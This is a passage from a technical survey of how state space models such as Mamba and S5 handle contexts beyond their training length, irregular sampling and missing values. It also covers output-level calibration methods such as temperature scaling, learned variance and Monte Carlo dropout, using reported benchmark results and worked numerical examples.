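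The same network can show both excessive decay and excessive retention, because some channels lose information quickly and others lose hardly any. Most of the detailed evidence for excessive decay comes from the original Mamba, while most of the evidence for excessive retention comes from Mamba-2.

### States outside the training range

Lu and colleagues ask where the state settles if the input never ends. Take a single entry that keeps a fixed share λ of itself at each step and receives independent random inputs with mean zero. After t steps, its average squared value is proportional to

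(1 − λ²ᵗ) / (1 − λ²)

With λ = 0.9, the entry's average square is close to its limit within a few dozen steps. With λ = 0.9999, it reaches 33% of the limit after 2,000 steps and 96% after 16,000, so it nearly triples beyond the training length. The eigenvalues of A determine λ for a given step size. Lu and colleagues prove a related result for a whole layer with a fixed transition matrix, and conclude that eigenvalues near 1 make the state explode while those near 0 make it vanish.

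In a Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters run on PG-19, the largest state norm (the state's length as a vector) in any layer was 166 at 4,000 tokens, 876 at 8,000 and 1,241 at 16,000. Perplexity rose from 10.5 to 25.5 and then 116 at the same lengths. Beyond 16,000 tokens the largest norm levelled off, but perplexity kept rising, to 1,479 at 64,000 tokens, so the norm can't fully explain the rise in perplexity.

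Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a more general explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis. Training sequences normally start from an empty state, so training covers only the states that arise within the training length. A model trained for long enough overfits to those states and predicts badly from any others. In their account, a large norm is not itself the problem. One of their retrained models handled long texts well even though its norm was larger than the original's at almost every position.

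They also measured how much the opening of a text still affects predictions much later, using a metric they call Effective Remembrance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the next-token probabilities computed with and without the opening, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. With about 8,000 tokens of context, removing the opening tokens greatly changed the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Words that far back should rarely matter so much in ordinary text.

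The best evidence for the hypothesis is an experiment in which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained three official Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, starting each sequence from a nonempty state. The models handled long sequences better when these starting states were more realistic. Random noise of a fixed size helped the smallest model slightly and the others not at all. Noise with the mean and variance of real final states helped the two smaller models but not the largest. Real final states, taken from other sequences, worked for all three on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

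The hypothesis is compatible with the other explanations, since slow convergence, excessive retention and growing step sizes can all take a state outside the training range. It is less specific than they are, because it does not identify which features of an unfamiliar state make the prediction worse.

Training length can affect how long a model retains earlier input, as well as the range of states. Rathjens and colleagues showed their models 16,384 patches of one character and then patches of another. After 8,192 patches of the second character, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches drew only that character, while a model trained on up to 4,096 still drew traces of the first. If this holds elsewhere, training on longer sequences could make a model slower to discard evidence from before a shift.

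### Remedies and their gains

Discarding tokens is the most direct way to slow the decay. In the worked example, a layer that skips seven of every eight tokens processes 2,000 of the 16,000, so the step sizes again add up to 1 and 37% of the first token survives. From a chosen layer onwards, Ben-Kish and colleagues' method, DeciMamba, ranks tokens by their average Δ and passes on only those with the largest values. Without retraining, it cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity at 20,000 tokens from over 100 to 18.3, and perplexity was still only 29.3 at 80,000. A 130-million-parameter Mamba fine-tuned on 2,000-token passkey tasks found 80% of passkeys at 16,000 tokens and none at 32,000, but with DeciMamba it found all of them at 128,000.

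LongMamba enlarges the receptive field, the stretch of text that can affect an output, only in the global channels. These channels skip any token whose Δ falls below a threshold, which rises with the length of the text. Ye and colleagues report perplexity below 20 at lengths up to 60,000 tokens in all three models they tested. On LongBench-E, a set of long reading and coding tasks, the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba scored 8.4% unmodified, 13.4% with DeciMamba and 17.3% with LongMamba. Ye and colleagues chose LongMamba's settings on the same benchmark, which may have inflated its score. Skipping a token prevents both the decay and the interference it would cause, so the success of these methods does not show whether decay or interference was the problem.

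Lu and colleagues rescale A instead. Halving A and halving Δ slow the decay equally, but Δ also multiplies the new input, so halving it weakens every new token as well. Their main method fits one scaling factor per layer, using 20 texts of the target length. They call this calibration, but it has nothing to do with whether confidence matches accuracy. Their PG-19 perplexities for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 are:

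| Method | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.5 | 115.7 | 1,479 |
| LongMamba | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Δ scaled, fitted factors (MambaExtend) | 4.3 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| A scaled, one constant factor | 11.1 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| A scaled, fitted factors | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The fitted factors more than halve perplexity even at 2,000 tokens, where sequence length causes little or no failure. Something besides correcting length failure must therefore contribute to the results in those two rows, so the change in perplexity along each row is better evidence than its level. By that standard, scaling A with fitted factors, scaling A by a constant and LongMamba all perform well. However, scaling A by a constant does not work for every model. In the original 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, it raised perplexity at 2,000 tokens from 9.7 to 44.7.

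Buitrago Ruiz and Gu start each training sequence from the final state of another, a method they call state passing. One time in ten, the sequence starts from an empty state instead, so that the model can still handle the beginning of a text. With 500 extra training steps using this method, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens kept their perplexity stable up to 128,000 tokens. In a separate test, small models learned to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters and then had to copy strings of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

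Chen and colleagues also carried states from one training sequence to the next, but found that larger models needed much longer sequences. The results may differ because they tested their models on a million tokens.

LongMamba's threshold and Lu and colleagues' fitted factors depend on the length of the input, so the user has to know that length at least roughly in advance. This is a problem for a monitor that runs continuously, because its input has no final length. State passing avoids this requirement but needs access to the weights and some further training.

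### Separating miscalibration from lost information

These studies mostly measure perplexity or task accuracy. Because perplexity is based on log loss, it mixes miscalibration with lost information. Suppose a model has to choose between two possible next tokens, and early in a text it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Here are two ways it could get worse:

| | Early | Late, case A | Late, case B |
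|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 77% |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 1.38 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Log loss after correcting the confidence | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.539 |

In case A, the model has lost information and its confidence has fallen to match. In case B, it is more accurate than in case A but overconfident by 13 points, though perplexity is the same in both. Replacing the model's 90% confidence with 77% in case B lowers the loss by 0.07, which is the part of the rise in loss since the early text that is due to miscalibration. The other 0.21 is due to lost information.

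The same separation is possible in a real model. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu already average log loss at each position over many texts, and an evaluator could record confidence and accuracy in the same run. The model should read the true text, not its own output, so that an early mistake does not affect everything after it. *Calibrated Interpretation* (2022) uses this method to measure token-level calibration in models that translate sentences into programs. The evaluator would then use half of the texts to fit a confidence correction for each band of positions, and measure how much it lowers the loss on the other half. That drop estimates the part of the miscalibration that this kind of correction can remove.

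Late passages may be harder or easier to predict than early ones, which could affect calibration regardless of context length. An evaluation can control for this by having the model predict the same tokens twice, once with the full context and once with only as much recent text as it had in training. If the model is overconfident only with the full context, the length of the context is the likely cause.

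A very high loss can by itself prove miscalibration. If a model's whole list of probabilities is calibrated, its average log loss can't exceed that of a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token. Counting the tokens in the test books would show whether a perplexity of 1,479 exceeds that limit. A similar limit applies to squared error. Rathjens and colleagues' models did worse than a constant guess of the average patch, which is impossible if the true patches average out to the predicted ones. Those models don't output probabilities, so this result shows biased predictions rather than misplaced confidence.

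No published study appears to measure calibration by position in an SSM beyond its training length. Effective Remembrance comes close, but it compares two predictions with each other, not with the token that follows. For other language models, *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) reports that confidence tends to rise with position in a generated summary. In one configuration, the median token probability levelled off above 0.9 after 20 tokens. The models wrote these short texts themselves, so the result is weak evidence about an SSM reading a long document.

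The equations do not determine whether the model becomes overconfident or underconfident either. If the state grows too large, it could widen the gaps between the scores and raise confidence, although the normalisation before the output layer limits this. The probabilities could also end up close to their long-run averages if the state loses most of its content, and they may then be well calibrated but not very useful.

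The remedies need the same test because, as Ben-Kish and colleagues warn, discarding tokens can remove critical information. A pump monitor that discards a faint early warning because its Δ was small could make a wrong prediction with high confidence, just like the monitor that lost its record of a spike.

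## Irregular sampling, gaps and missing values

The time between inputs can vary widely. Nurses measure blood pressure every few minutes in a crisis and a few times a day afterwards, and a sensor with a weak battery may send no data for hours. An SSM updates its state once per input, so it treats a one-minute gap and a one-day gap alike unless it receives the timing in some form. Researchers have found good ways to supply the timing, but they have mostly tested them on accuracy rather than calibration.

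### Three ways to handle uneven times

Suppose a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure at 8:00, 8:05 and 14:05. Resampling to an hourly grid could average the first two readings and fill 9:00 to 13:00 with copies of that average. Unless a mask marks the copies as missing, the layer processes them as five new, identical readings.

Another option is to keep the three readings and add the elapsed time as an extra input. The network then has to learn how to account for a gap, and it may learn this only for the gap lengths in its training data.

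The elapsed time can also serve as the step size. With Δ = 0.1 per hour, the one-entry layer with A = −1 keeps 90% of its state over one hour, 55% over six and 9% over 24. Six hourly steps without input also leave 55%, so forgetting depends on elapsed time rather than the number of steps.

### S5 with a different step size at each reading

S5 can use the elapsed time in this way because its parallel scan accepts a different Ā at every step. Smith and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum. The network received 50 noisy images taken at irregular times and had to output the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle. The table shows the squared error averaged over 20 training runs. CRU is an earlier recurrent model that makes Kalman-style updates between observations.

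| Model | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| S5, elapsed time as step size | 3.41 |
| S5, elapsed time as an extra input | 4.13 |
| S5, elapsed time ignored | 6.68 |
| CRU | 3.94 |

The extra input recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy the model lost by ignoring time. The network also predicted a variance, so it could have given intervals. Smith and colleagues report only the squared error, so their results don't show whether this variance was correct or grew after long gaps.

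Their second test was a real shift in sampling rate. They trained S5 to recognise 35 spoken words from audio with 16,000 samples per second, then dropped every other sample and doubled Δ to match. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.5%. An ordinary convolutional network, which has no step size to adjust, fell from 95.5% to 7.3%. S5's confidence would have to fall by two points to stay calibrated, but they did not measure confidence. The method also requires someone to notice that the rate has changed.

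### Mamba's gate is not a clock

Mamba already computes the step size Δ from the current input to control how much the model forgets, so elapsed time can only enter as another input to that computation. *TIDES* (Soydan, Bessa and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing keeps Δ proportional to the real gap outside the training range.

A step size learned from the gap between readings can be wrong at gaps outside the training range. Suppose the step size is Δ = softplus(w × gap + b), and training sets w and b so that Δ equals the gap at gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, which gives w ≈ 1.68 and b ≈ −1.27. At a gap of 1, Δ is 0.92, which is nearly right, but at a gap of 0.1 it is 0.29, almost three times too large. With A = −1, ten steps at a gap of 0.1 should leave 37% of the state, but in this model they leave 6%. More frequent readings would therefore make the state decay faster.

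In a simulation by Soydan and colleagues, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 failed at a time step shorter than any they were trained on. The simulation has a row of 40 detectors that glow after a flash and then fade at one of three rates, depending on their zone. The models were trained on time steps between 0.5 and 1.5 and tested on steps from 0.1 to 2. At a step of 0.1, the relative error was 154% for Mamba-2 and 141% for Mamba-3, where 100% is the error of always predicting the average. S5's error was steady across time steps but never low, because its fixed matrices could not represent three rates of fading at once.

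The paper's own model, TIDES, uses the real elapsed time as the step size and makes the decay rate depend on the input instead. Its error at a step of 0.1 was 6.6%. The test suits TIDES unusually well because the simulated glow follows the same equation as the model's state. The result is therefore better evidence of Mamba's problem than of TIDES's general superiority.

They also tested recordings of worm movement. The models trained with a random half of the readings removed and received the original timestamps. The three Mamba versions matched TIDES with up to 70% of the test readings removed. At 90%, their accuracy fell from about 0.7 to between 0.4 and 0.6, while TIDES stayed near 0.74. TIDES received the same sparse readings, so lost information can't be the main reason for Mamba's fall. The test is a poor guide to S5, which scored near chance at every removal rate in this small version,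 although Soydan and colleagues list 81% for S5 on the full recordings.

*STREAM* (2024) introduces a model of the same name that changes Mamba more directly. In Mamba's code, Δ sets both how much of the old state survives and how strongly the new input enters. STREAM separates the two:

Δ_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) × softplus(δ)

B_i = Γ_i × Linear(u_i),  Γ_i = softplus(Linear(u_i))

Here t_i is the time of event i, u_i is its content and δ is a learned timescale. Only the real gap controls forgetting, and the content controls the strength of the input. If the gap also controlled input strength, the second of two events at the same instant would have Δ = 0 and no effect. After a long gap, the input would be too strong. With Δ = 0.1 per hour, the rule in Mamba's code would give the first reading after a 24-hour gap a weight of 2.4, which pushes the state well beyond its usual range.

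STREAM can also process points in space, with a coordinate in place of time. On the hardest version of a benchmark of scanned indoor objects, it raised the best accuracy of a Mamba-based model from 82.5% to 85.3%, though it averaged 84.4% over five runs. On spoken words converted into streams of sensor events, validation accuracy rose from 86.8% with plain Mamba to 87.9% with STREAM. On hand gestures filmed by an event camera, the rise from 98.6% to 99.2% was within the noise.

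In the pump example, an unfamiliar reading raised Δ and erased the record of a pressure spike. STREAM's design prevents this, although a reading can still overwhelm the state by entering with a large Γ. The design also prevents the model from forgetting earlier readings when the content of a new one calls for it. No published work measures how either effect changes calibration. *MASCIT* (2026) describes a classifier for irregular series in which the input-dependence of Δ, B and C can be switched on or off separately.

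### A forecaster tested across sampling rates

*FlowState* (Graf, Ortner and colleagues, 2025) is a general-purpose forecaster built on an S5 encoder. The user scales the step size Δ by 24 divided by the number of readings in one seasonal cycle. Hourly data with a daily cycle gets a factor of 1, and the same data recorded every 15 minutes gets 0.25. The decoder produces a continuous curve that can be sampled at any interval, so the forecast has the same time spacing as the input.

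The FlowState paper tests unfamiliar sampling rates by thinning 15-minute data from an electricity transformer to intervals of up to 135 minutes. FlowState had a lower absolute error than three other forecasters at most sampling intervals. Its lead was largest at unusual intervals such as 105 minutes, while some of the other forecasters caught up at common ones such as 30 and 60 minutes. The test scored only a single predicted value at each time, so it provides no evidence about prediction intervals.

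GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks with many sampling rates, provides some evidence on probabilistic forecasts. The table compares versions of a small FlowState model. MASE is a scaled absolute error for the central forecast, and CRPS measures the error of the whole predicted distribution. Lower is better for both.

| Version | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.725 | 0.502 |
| No adjustment for sampling rate | 0.799 | 0.553 |
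| Δ also depends on the input, as in Mamba | 0.749 | 0.521 |

Removing the adjustment raised both scores by about 10%, and making Δ selective raised both by 3% to 4%. The distributions therefore worsened about as much as the central forecasts, so there is no sign of a separate loss of calibration. But CRPS combines calibration with sharpness, and only coverage at each sampling rate would show whether calibration itself got worse.

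Even a correctly scaled step size can't recover what happened between readings. Graf and colleagues prove that, for one layer and a smoothly changing input, the states from two sampling rates differ by at most

(‖B‖ M / α) × the longer sampling interval

where M is the fastest rate at which the input changes and α is the slowest decay rate. If the temperature changes by at most 0.5 degrees per hour, and B and α are both 1 per hour, hourly readings can put the state off by 0.5 degrees compared with more frequent ones. Six-hourly readings can put it off by 3. A calibrated forecaster would usually need wider intervals at the slower rate, and scaling Δ does not guarantee them.

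### What a long gap does to confidence

This example is inferred from the equations and uses invented numbers. In the layer that keeps 90% of its state per hour, each state entry shrinks to about 8% of its former value after 24 hours without a new reading. The model's confidence in a prediction made at that point need not shrink too.

Suppose the state before the gap is (1.4, 0.2), and the output layer computes the probability of dangerously low blood pressure from a score of twice the first entry, which gives 94%. After the missing day, the state is (0.13, 0.02) and the probability is 56%. But many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a vector by its overall size. Because the gap changed only the state's length and not its direction, normalising gives (1.4, 0.2) again, and the probability returns to 94%.

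A Mamba block is more complicated. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) describes how the block normalises its input and then adds its result to a residual connection, a path that carries the original input around the state. The next block normalises the sum. If the residual path carries little during the gap, this normalisation enlarges the faded state, as in the example. If it carries a lot, the confidence depends mainly on what the preprocessing substituted for the missing reading. Forward filling substitutes the last measured value at full strength, however old it is.

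A new reading doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Under zero-order hold, the new reading gains whatever weight the old state loses. Starting from an empty state, 24 hourly readings of 1 bring the state to 0.91, and so does a single reading of 1 after a 24-hour gap. The layer computes the state as if the single reading had held all day, so the two histories can't be distinguished in later layers from this state alone.

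Lower confidence after a gap would not prove that the model is calibrated either. The 56% is this output layer's prediction for a nearly empty state. Training fits that prediction mostly to the start of each record, when the state is also nearly empty, and newly admitted patients may differ from patients whose monitoring has stopped. A Kalman filter, in contrast, has an explicit rule that increases its variance during a gap.

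An evaluator can test this inference by taking complete records, deleting the last 1, 6 or 24 hours before each prediction, and comparing confidence with accuracy (or coverage with its target) at each gap length. The patients and outcomes stay the same, so differences between patients can't explain the result. To check the mechanism, the evaluator can multiply the state by 0.1 and leave everything else unchanged. If the probability barely moves, the later layers are removing most of the effect of the state's size. No published study appears to report an SSM's calibration by gap length.

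### Scoring the reliability of each value

Kim and Park (2026), in *ReTAMamba*, deal with stale values before they reach the Mamba layers. Their model fills a missing measurement with the last known value and gives it a weight. An actual measurement has a weight of 1, and a filled-in value has

weight = exp(−λ × time since the last measurement)

where the model learns a separate λ for each clinical variable. Filled-in vital signs, such as heart rate, lost weight faster on average (λ = 0.204) than filled-in laboratory results (0.164). If these rates are per hour, a value filled in six hours after the last measurement has a weight of 29% for a vital sign and 37% for a laboratory result. The model uses the weights to average the data over windows of one, two and four hours. It adds figures such as the share of values actually measured, arranges the summaries in order of time, and passes the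 32 most useful ones to Mamba.

The task was to predict death in hospital from 17 variables recorded in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better), which measures how well a model ranks the patients who died above the others when deaths are rare.

| Dataset | Plain Mamba | Best other model | ReTAMamba | ReTAMamba without the weights |
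|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| eICU | 0.351 | 0.372 | 0.384 | 0.367 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 0.468 | 0.501 | 0.520 | 0.487 |

Without the reliability weights, ReTAMamba performs worse than the best other model on all three datasets. Putting the summaries in chronological order matters about as much.

Kim and Park also measured calibration, but only on eICU. ReTAMamba had an ECE of 0.221 and a Brier score of 0.162, the best of the 11 models they compared. Plain Mamba had 0.262 and 0.181, and a transformer had 0.257 and 0.183. As in the two hospital comparisons described earlier, Mamba and the transformer scored nearly the same.

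The improvement is real, but an average gap of 22 percentage points between stated and observed risk is still very poor. If fewer than about 20% of the patients died, predicting the average risk for everyone would have produced a better Brier score than any of the models. Deaths in intensive care are usually rarer than that, and Kim and Park describe the outcome as highly imbalanced. Because all 11 models did badly, the cause is probably the shared training procedure. For example, giving extra weight to the rare deaths during training would inflate every predicted risk. The training and test patients also came from the same databases, so the result does not show how calibration changes under distribution shift. Kim and Park also do not split the errors by the age of the data.

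### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

An imputer estimates missing values. A diffusion model does this by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, guided by the observed values. Each run gives a different plausible set of estimates, so the spread over many runs can serve as an uncertainty interval.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2022), in *Diffusion-based Time Series Imputation and Forecasting with Structured State Space Models*, introduced SSSD, a diffusion model that uses S4 layers to remove noise. They report that it matches or beats earlier probabilistic imputers, including in "blackouts", when every channel is missing at once. SSSD can also forecast, by treating the future as one long gap at the end of the series. The evidence for this use is weaker, as the survey *Diffusion Models for Time Series Applications* (2023) notes that in the SSSD paper's experiments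 the diffusion approach performed worse than forecasters such as Autoformer.

In *TIMBA*, Solís-García, Nepomuceno and colleagues (2024) put bidirectional Mamba layers into a diffusion imputer and tested it on air quality data from Beijing and traffic data from California. They drew 100 samples for each missing value, enough to form a 90% interval and check its coverage. However, they kept only the median and scored its error, so their results don't show whether the intervals would be calibrated.

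The errors show how much the intervals would have to widen. On the Los Angeles traffic data, the mean squared error rose from 7.6 with 10% of the values missing to 21.6 with 90% missing, so a typical error grew by a factor of about 1.7. If the errors are normal and the 90% intervals kept their original width, coverage would fall to 67%. Long gaps also raised the error more than scattered ones. The mean squared error was 10.4 with 17% of the values missing, partly in blocks of one to four hours, but 8.4 with 31% missing at scattered points. The models for the two tests were trained on different patterns of missing data, but linear interpolation, which needs no training, showed the same contrast (33.8 against 14.8). A test of an imputer's intervals should therefore report coverage by gap length as well as by the share of missing values.

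Using only the median filling can also make the next model overconfident. Suppose 70 of 100 fillings put a patient's blood pressure near normal, where a classifier gives a 2% risk, and 30 put it dangerously low, where the classifier gives 80%. The median filling leads to a risk of 2%, while averaging the classifier's output over all 100 fillings gives about 25%. The average is the better estimate, provided the imputer produces low values about as often as they occur.

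### When the measuring policy changes

Solís-García and colleagues focus on data missing at random, meaning that, given the recorded values, whether a value is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Hospital data often break this assumption. In the eICU records, Kim and Park found that patients who later died generally had more frequent and more recent measurements of blood pressure, temperature and blood acidity. A model can use that pattern to predict death, but its probabilities then depend on how staff decide whom to measure.

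In an invented example, 10% of patients deteriorate at every hospital, but the hospitals order a certain blood test for different shares of their patients. A model trained at hospital A predicts deterioration using only whether staff ordered the test.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B: half as many tests | Hospital C: tests everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, among patients who deteriorate | 80% | 40% | 100% |
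| Tested, among stable patients | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| True risk if tested | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| True risk if not tested | 2.7% | 6.9% | no such patients |

Patients are equally ill at all three hospitals, and the model still predicts risks of 31% and 2.7% at each. At hospital B it understates the risk of untested patients by more than half, and at hospital C it predicts three times the actual risk for every patient.

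A physical step size does not prevent this. It makes the state decay correctly when readings are further apart, but the model still learns what a long gap implies from the training hospital, where it may have been a sign of good health. ReTAMamba is probably vulnerable too, because its summaries include how many values were measured and how old they are. The model could therefore underestimate how sick patients are at a hospital that measures less often. Removing the masks and timing features would reduce the risk but also discard information that is useful in the original hospital. The Mamba model transferred from Stanford to Columbia may have encountered this kind of shift, since Columbia's records contain events on far more days per patient.

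Most tests of irregular sampling do not cover this problem. As Soydan and colleagues note, researchers usually create irregular data by dropping readings at random from a regular series, which removes any link between a gap and the reason for it. Their own worm experiment also drops readings at random.

Dropping readings at random is still useful as a comparison. Before moving a model to a hospital that measures half as often, an evaluator can randomly delete half the readings from the original test set and measure calibration again. If the model stays calibrated on the reduced test set but not at the new hospital, fewer readings alone are not the cause. Likely causes then include the change in who gets measured and differences in the patients and their treatment.

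## Producing and correcting probabilities at the output

The easiest ways to correct poor calibration do not change the recurrence. Some rescale a trained network's probabilities, while others add an output for the width of an interval or compare several predictions for the same input. These methods work with almost any network, so most of the evidence comes from models other than SSMs. They can all be unreliable under shift because their uncertainty estimates are based on data similar to the training set.

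### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the network's scores z by a single number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant T before the softmax. An engineer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data the network did not train on. The weights and the top class stay the same. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 2, the softmax gives the higher one 88%. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 1 and the confidence to 73%. A T below 1 raises confidence.

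Temperature scaling works well on familiar data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it cut the ECE of one image classifier from 4.16% to 1.14%. But the fitted T only reflects how overconfident the network was on the data used to fit it. Suppose T = 2 is right for familiar data, so that a score difference of 2 means a 73% chance of being correct. If the right temperature after a shift is 4, the same difference means only a 62% chance, but the corrected model still gives 73%.

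*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks pretrained on images, many of them satellite images, found that a temperature fitted on clear images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones. The average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 in models pretrained on satellite data, and from 0.241 to 0.251 in general-purpose models.

As noted for MambaVision, a correction that fixes underconfidence on familiar data can cause overconfidence on shifted data. In temperature scaling, this risk arises when the fitted T is below 1. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that graph networks are often underconfident on familiar data, so they face the same risk. Hekler and colleagues found that corrections of this kind helped current image classifiers mainly under the two mildest levels of corruption. More flexible methods, which fit a curve instead of one number,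 lost their advantage over temperature scaling as the shift grew.

Temperature scaling cannot correct some errors. After the unfamiliar reading erased its memory of a spike, the pump monitor gave a 19% probability of a fault. T = 2 raises this to 33%, but no value of T can raise it above 50%. Changed label frequencies cause a similar problem. When faults become rarer, the detector described earlier should lower its 80% to 31%, and temperature scaling cannot make this change because it crosses 50%. Subtracting 2.2 from the detector's score makes the correction exactly, provided that nothing else has changed and the engineer knows the new frequency of faults.

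If the inputs have changed, the engineer can refit T on the old labelled data, giving more weight to the kinds of examples that are now more common. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* lists two conditions for this importance weighting: the relation between inputs and labels must be unchanged, and the old data must cover the new inputs. A new kind of sensor failure breaks the second condition, because the old data contain no examples of it to weight.

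### What helps under natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and compared ten ways of correcting their probabilities after training. The classifiers were all convolutional networks or transformers, so the results may not carry over to SSMs.

For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images to the data used to fit the correction. Photographs of textures worked even for mammograms, and a set about 10% as large as the familiar data gave a good balance. With this addition, temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shift. Presumably these images raise the temperature because no confident answer is right for a texture. In the example above, they might raise T from 2 to 3, which would lower confidence to 66%. Confidence would then be 4 points too high on shifted data instead of 11, but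 7 points too low on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off, with some models clearly worse calibrated on familiar data.

They also tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each input according to how far the input is from known examples in the network's feature space. It helped a lot on mammograms, made little difference on many datasets and made results worse on some. In a Mamba, its effect would also depend on which features the engineer chose, because Wagh and Singh found that unrelated sentences can have similar final states.

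Changes to training can also improve calibration. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one, such as 97.5% when there are two classes. Entropy regularisation favours predictions that spread probability more widely. Together they gave the lowest ECE before correction on seven of the eight datasets, but they often worsened calibration on familiar data. After a post-training correction, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

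With an SSM, an engineer could also fit a separate temperature for each range of gap lengths, because the time since the last reading is known at prediction time. The engineer could create the data for fitting these temperatures by deleting recent readings from labelled records. This is only a suggestion, and it would cover only the shifts the engineer can simulate.

### Predicting a variance

A forecaster can learn to give its own intervals if it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The usual training loss comes from the Gaussian likelihood. For a true value y, and leaving out a constant, it is

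(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a large σ. If the squared error averages 4, the loss is 2.00 at σ = 1, 1.19 at σ = 2 and 1.51 at σ = 4. The best σ is the typical size of the error, and the network can learn a different σ for each kind of input.

*Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty propagation* (Pessoa, Campitelli and colleagues, 2025) applies this in Mamba-ProbTSF, which has two networks that read the same past values. S-Mamba, a Mamba-based forecaster, predicts the mean, and a fully connected network predicts σ. The mean network first trains alone on squared error, and then both train together on the loss above.

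Pessoa and colleagues check the intervals by dividing each error by its predicted σ. If the forecasts are right, these standardised errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The errors matched this distribution almost exactly on two synthetic datasets, one of noisy sine waves and one of a noisy nonlinear oscillator.

For the hourly electricity use of 321 customers, 73% of true values fell within one σ of the forecast, 93% within two and 98% within three. A normal distribution would give 68%, 95% and 99.7%. Only the narrowest interval was conservative, although Pessoa and colleagues describe the estimates as conservative. About 2% of values fell outside three σ, roughly seven times as many as a normal distribution would give, so a grid operator using these estimates to plan for rare peaks would be underprepared. For road traffic, 84% of values fell within one σ and 96% within two,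 but rare traffic jams still produced very large standardised errors.

The choice of network for σ mattered, because S-Mamba overestimated the uncertainty on the electricity data when it predicted σ as well as the mean. Both versions failed on Brownian motion, in which each value is the previous one plus random noise. The right forecast is the last value, with a σ that grows as the square root of the horizon, from 1 after one step to 5 after 25 steps. Pessoa and colleagues attribute the failure to the deterministic equations of SSMs. That explanation seems incomplete, because the correct widths are the same for every input, and a fully connected network could in principle produce them from constants in its last layer. The cause may instead be the training or the forecast of the mean.

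None of these tests involved a deliberate shift, where a learned variance is least reliable. The network learns σ from its errors on the training data, so it can capture aleatoric uncertainty, such as noisier demand in the evening, but nothing makes σ grow on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a forecaster of electricity demand learned that σ is 4 at 10 degrees and 2 at 30, and extends this trend to predict a σ of 1.4 in its first heatwave, at 40 degrees. If its errors there have a standard deviation of 5, its 90% intervals contain the true value only 36% of the time.

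If an SSM computes σ from the same state as the mean, an input that erases that state removes the evidence both outputs depend on. Mamba-ProbTSF avoids this because its σ network reads the past values directly, but that network was still trained only on in-distribution data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time. It runs the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and uses the spread of the predictions as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If the network also predicts a variance, the total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. For example, if the predicted standard deviation is 2 and the means have a standard deviation of 1.5, the total standard deviation is 2.5.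 The method needs only one trained network, but 50 passes take about 50 times as much computation as one.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether uncertainty estimates grow where a network has no training data. They fitted small networks to noisy points on a curve, leaving a gap in the middle. Two Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but Monte Carlo dropout gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. An ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points produced a more sensible pattern, but it requires training several networks. Djupskås and colleagues used simple problems and say that fully rejecting Monte Carlo dropout would take further experiments.

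The arithmetic of dropout suggests why this happens. If an output is a sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, and dropout removes each with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the output is

p / (1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

The uncertainty estimated with dropout depends on the size of the contributions being dropped, not on how much training data lay nearby. In the pump example, the fault score is 8h − 2. If dropout acts on h with p = 0.15, the score's standard deviation is 1.8 when the memory of the spike is intact (h = 0.55) and 0.2 after the unfamiliar reading has erased it (h = 0.07), so the estimated uncertainty falls when the model loses its evidence.

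The width of the intervals also depends on how often dropout draws a new mask. In the one-entry layer with Δ = 0.1, a constant input of 1 and dropout on the input with p = 0.15, drawing a new mask at every step makes the state average over many masks, and its standard deviation settles to 0.09. Keeping one mask for the whole sequence gives a standard deviation of 0.42, so the intervals are more than four times as wide at the same dropout rate.

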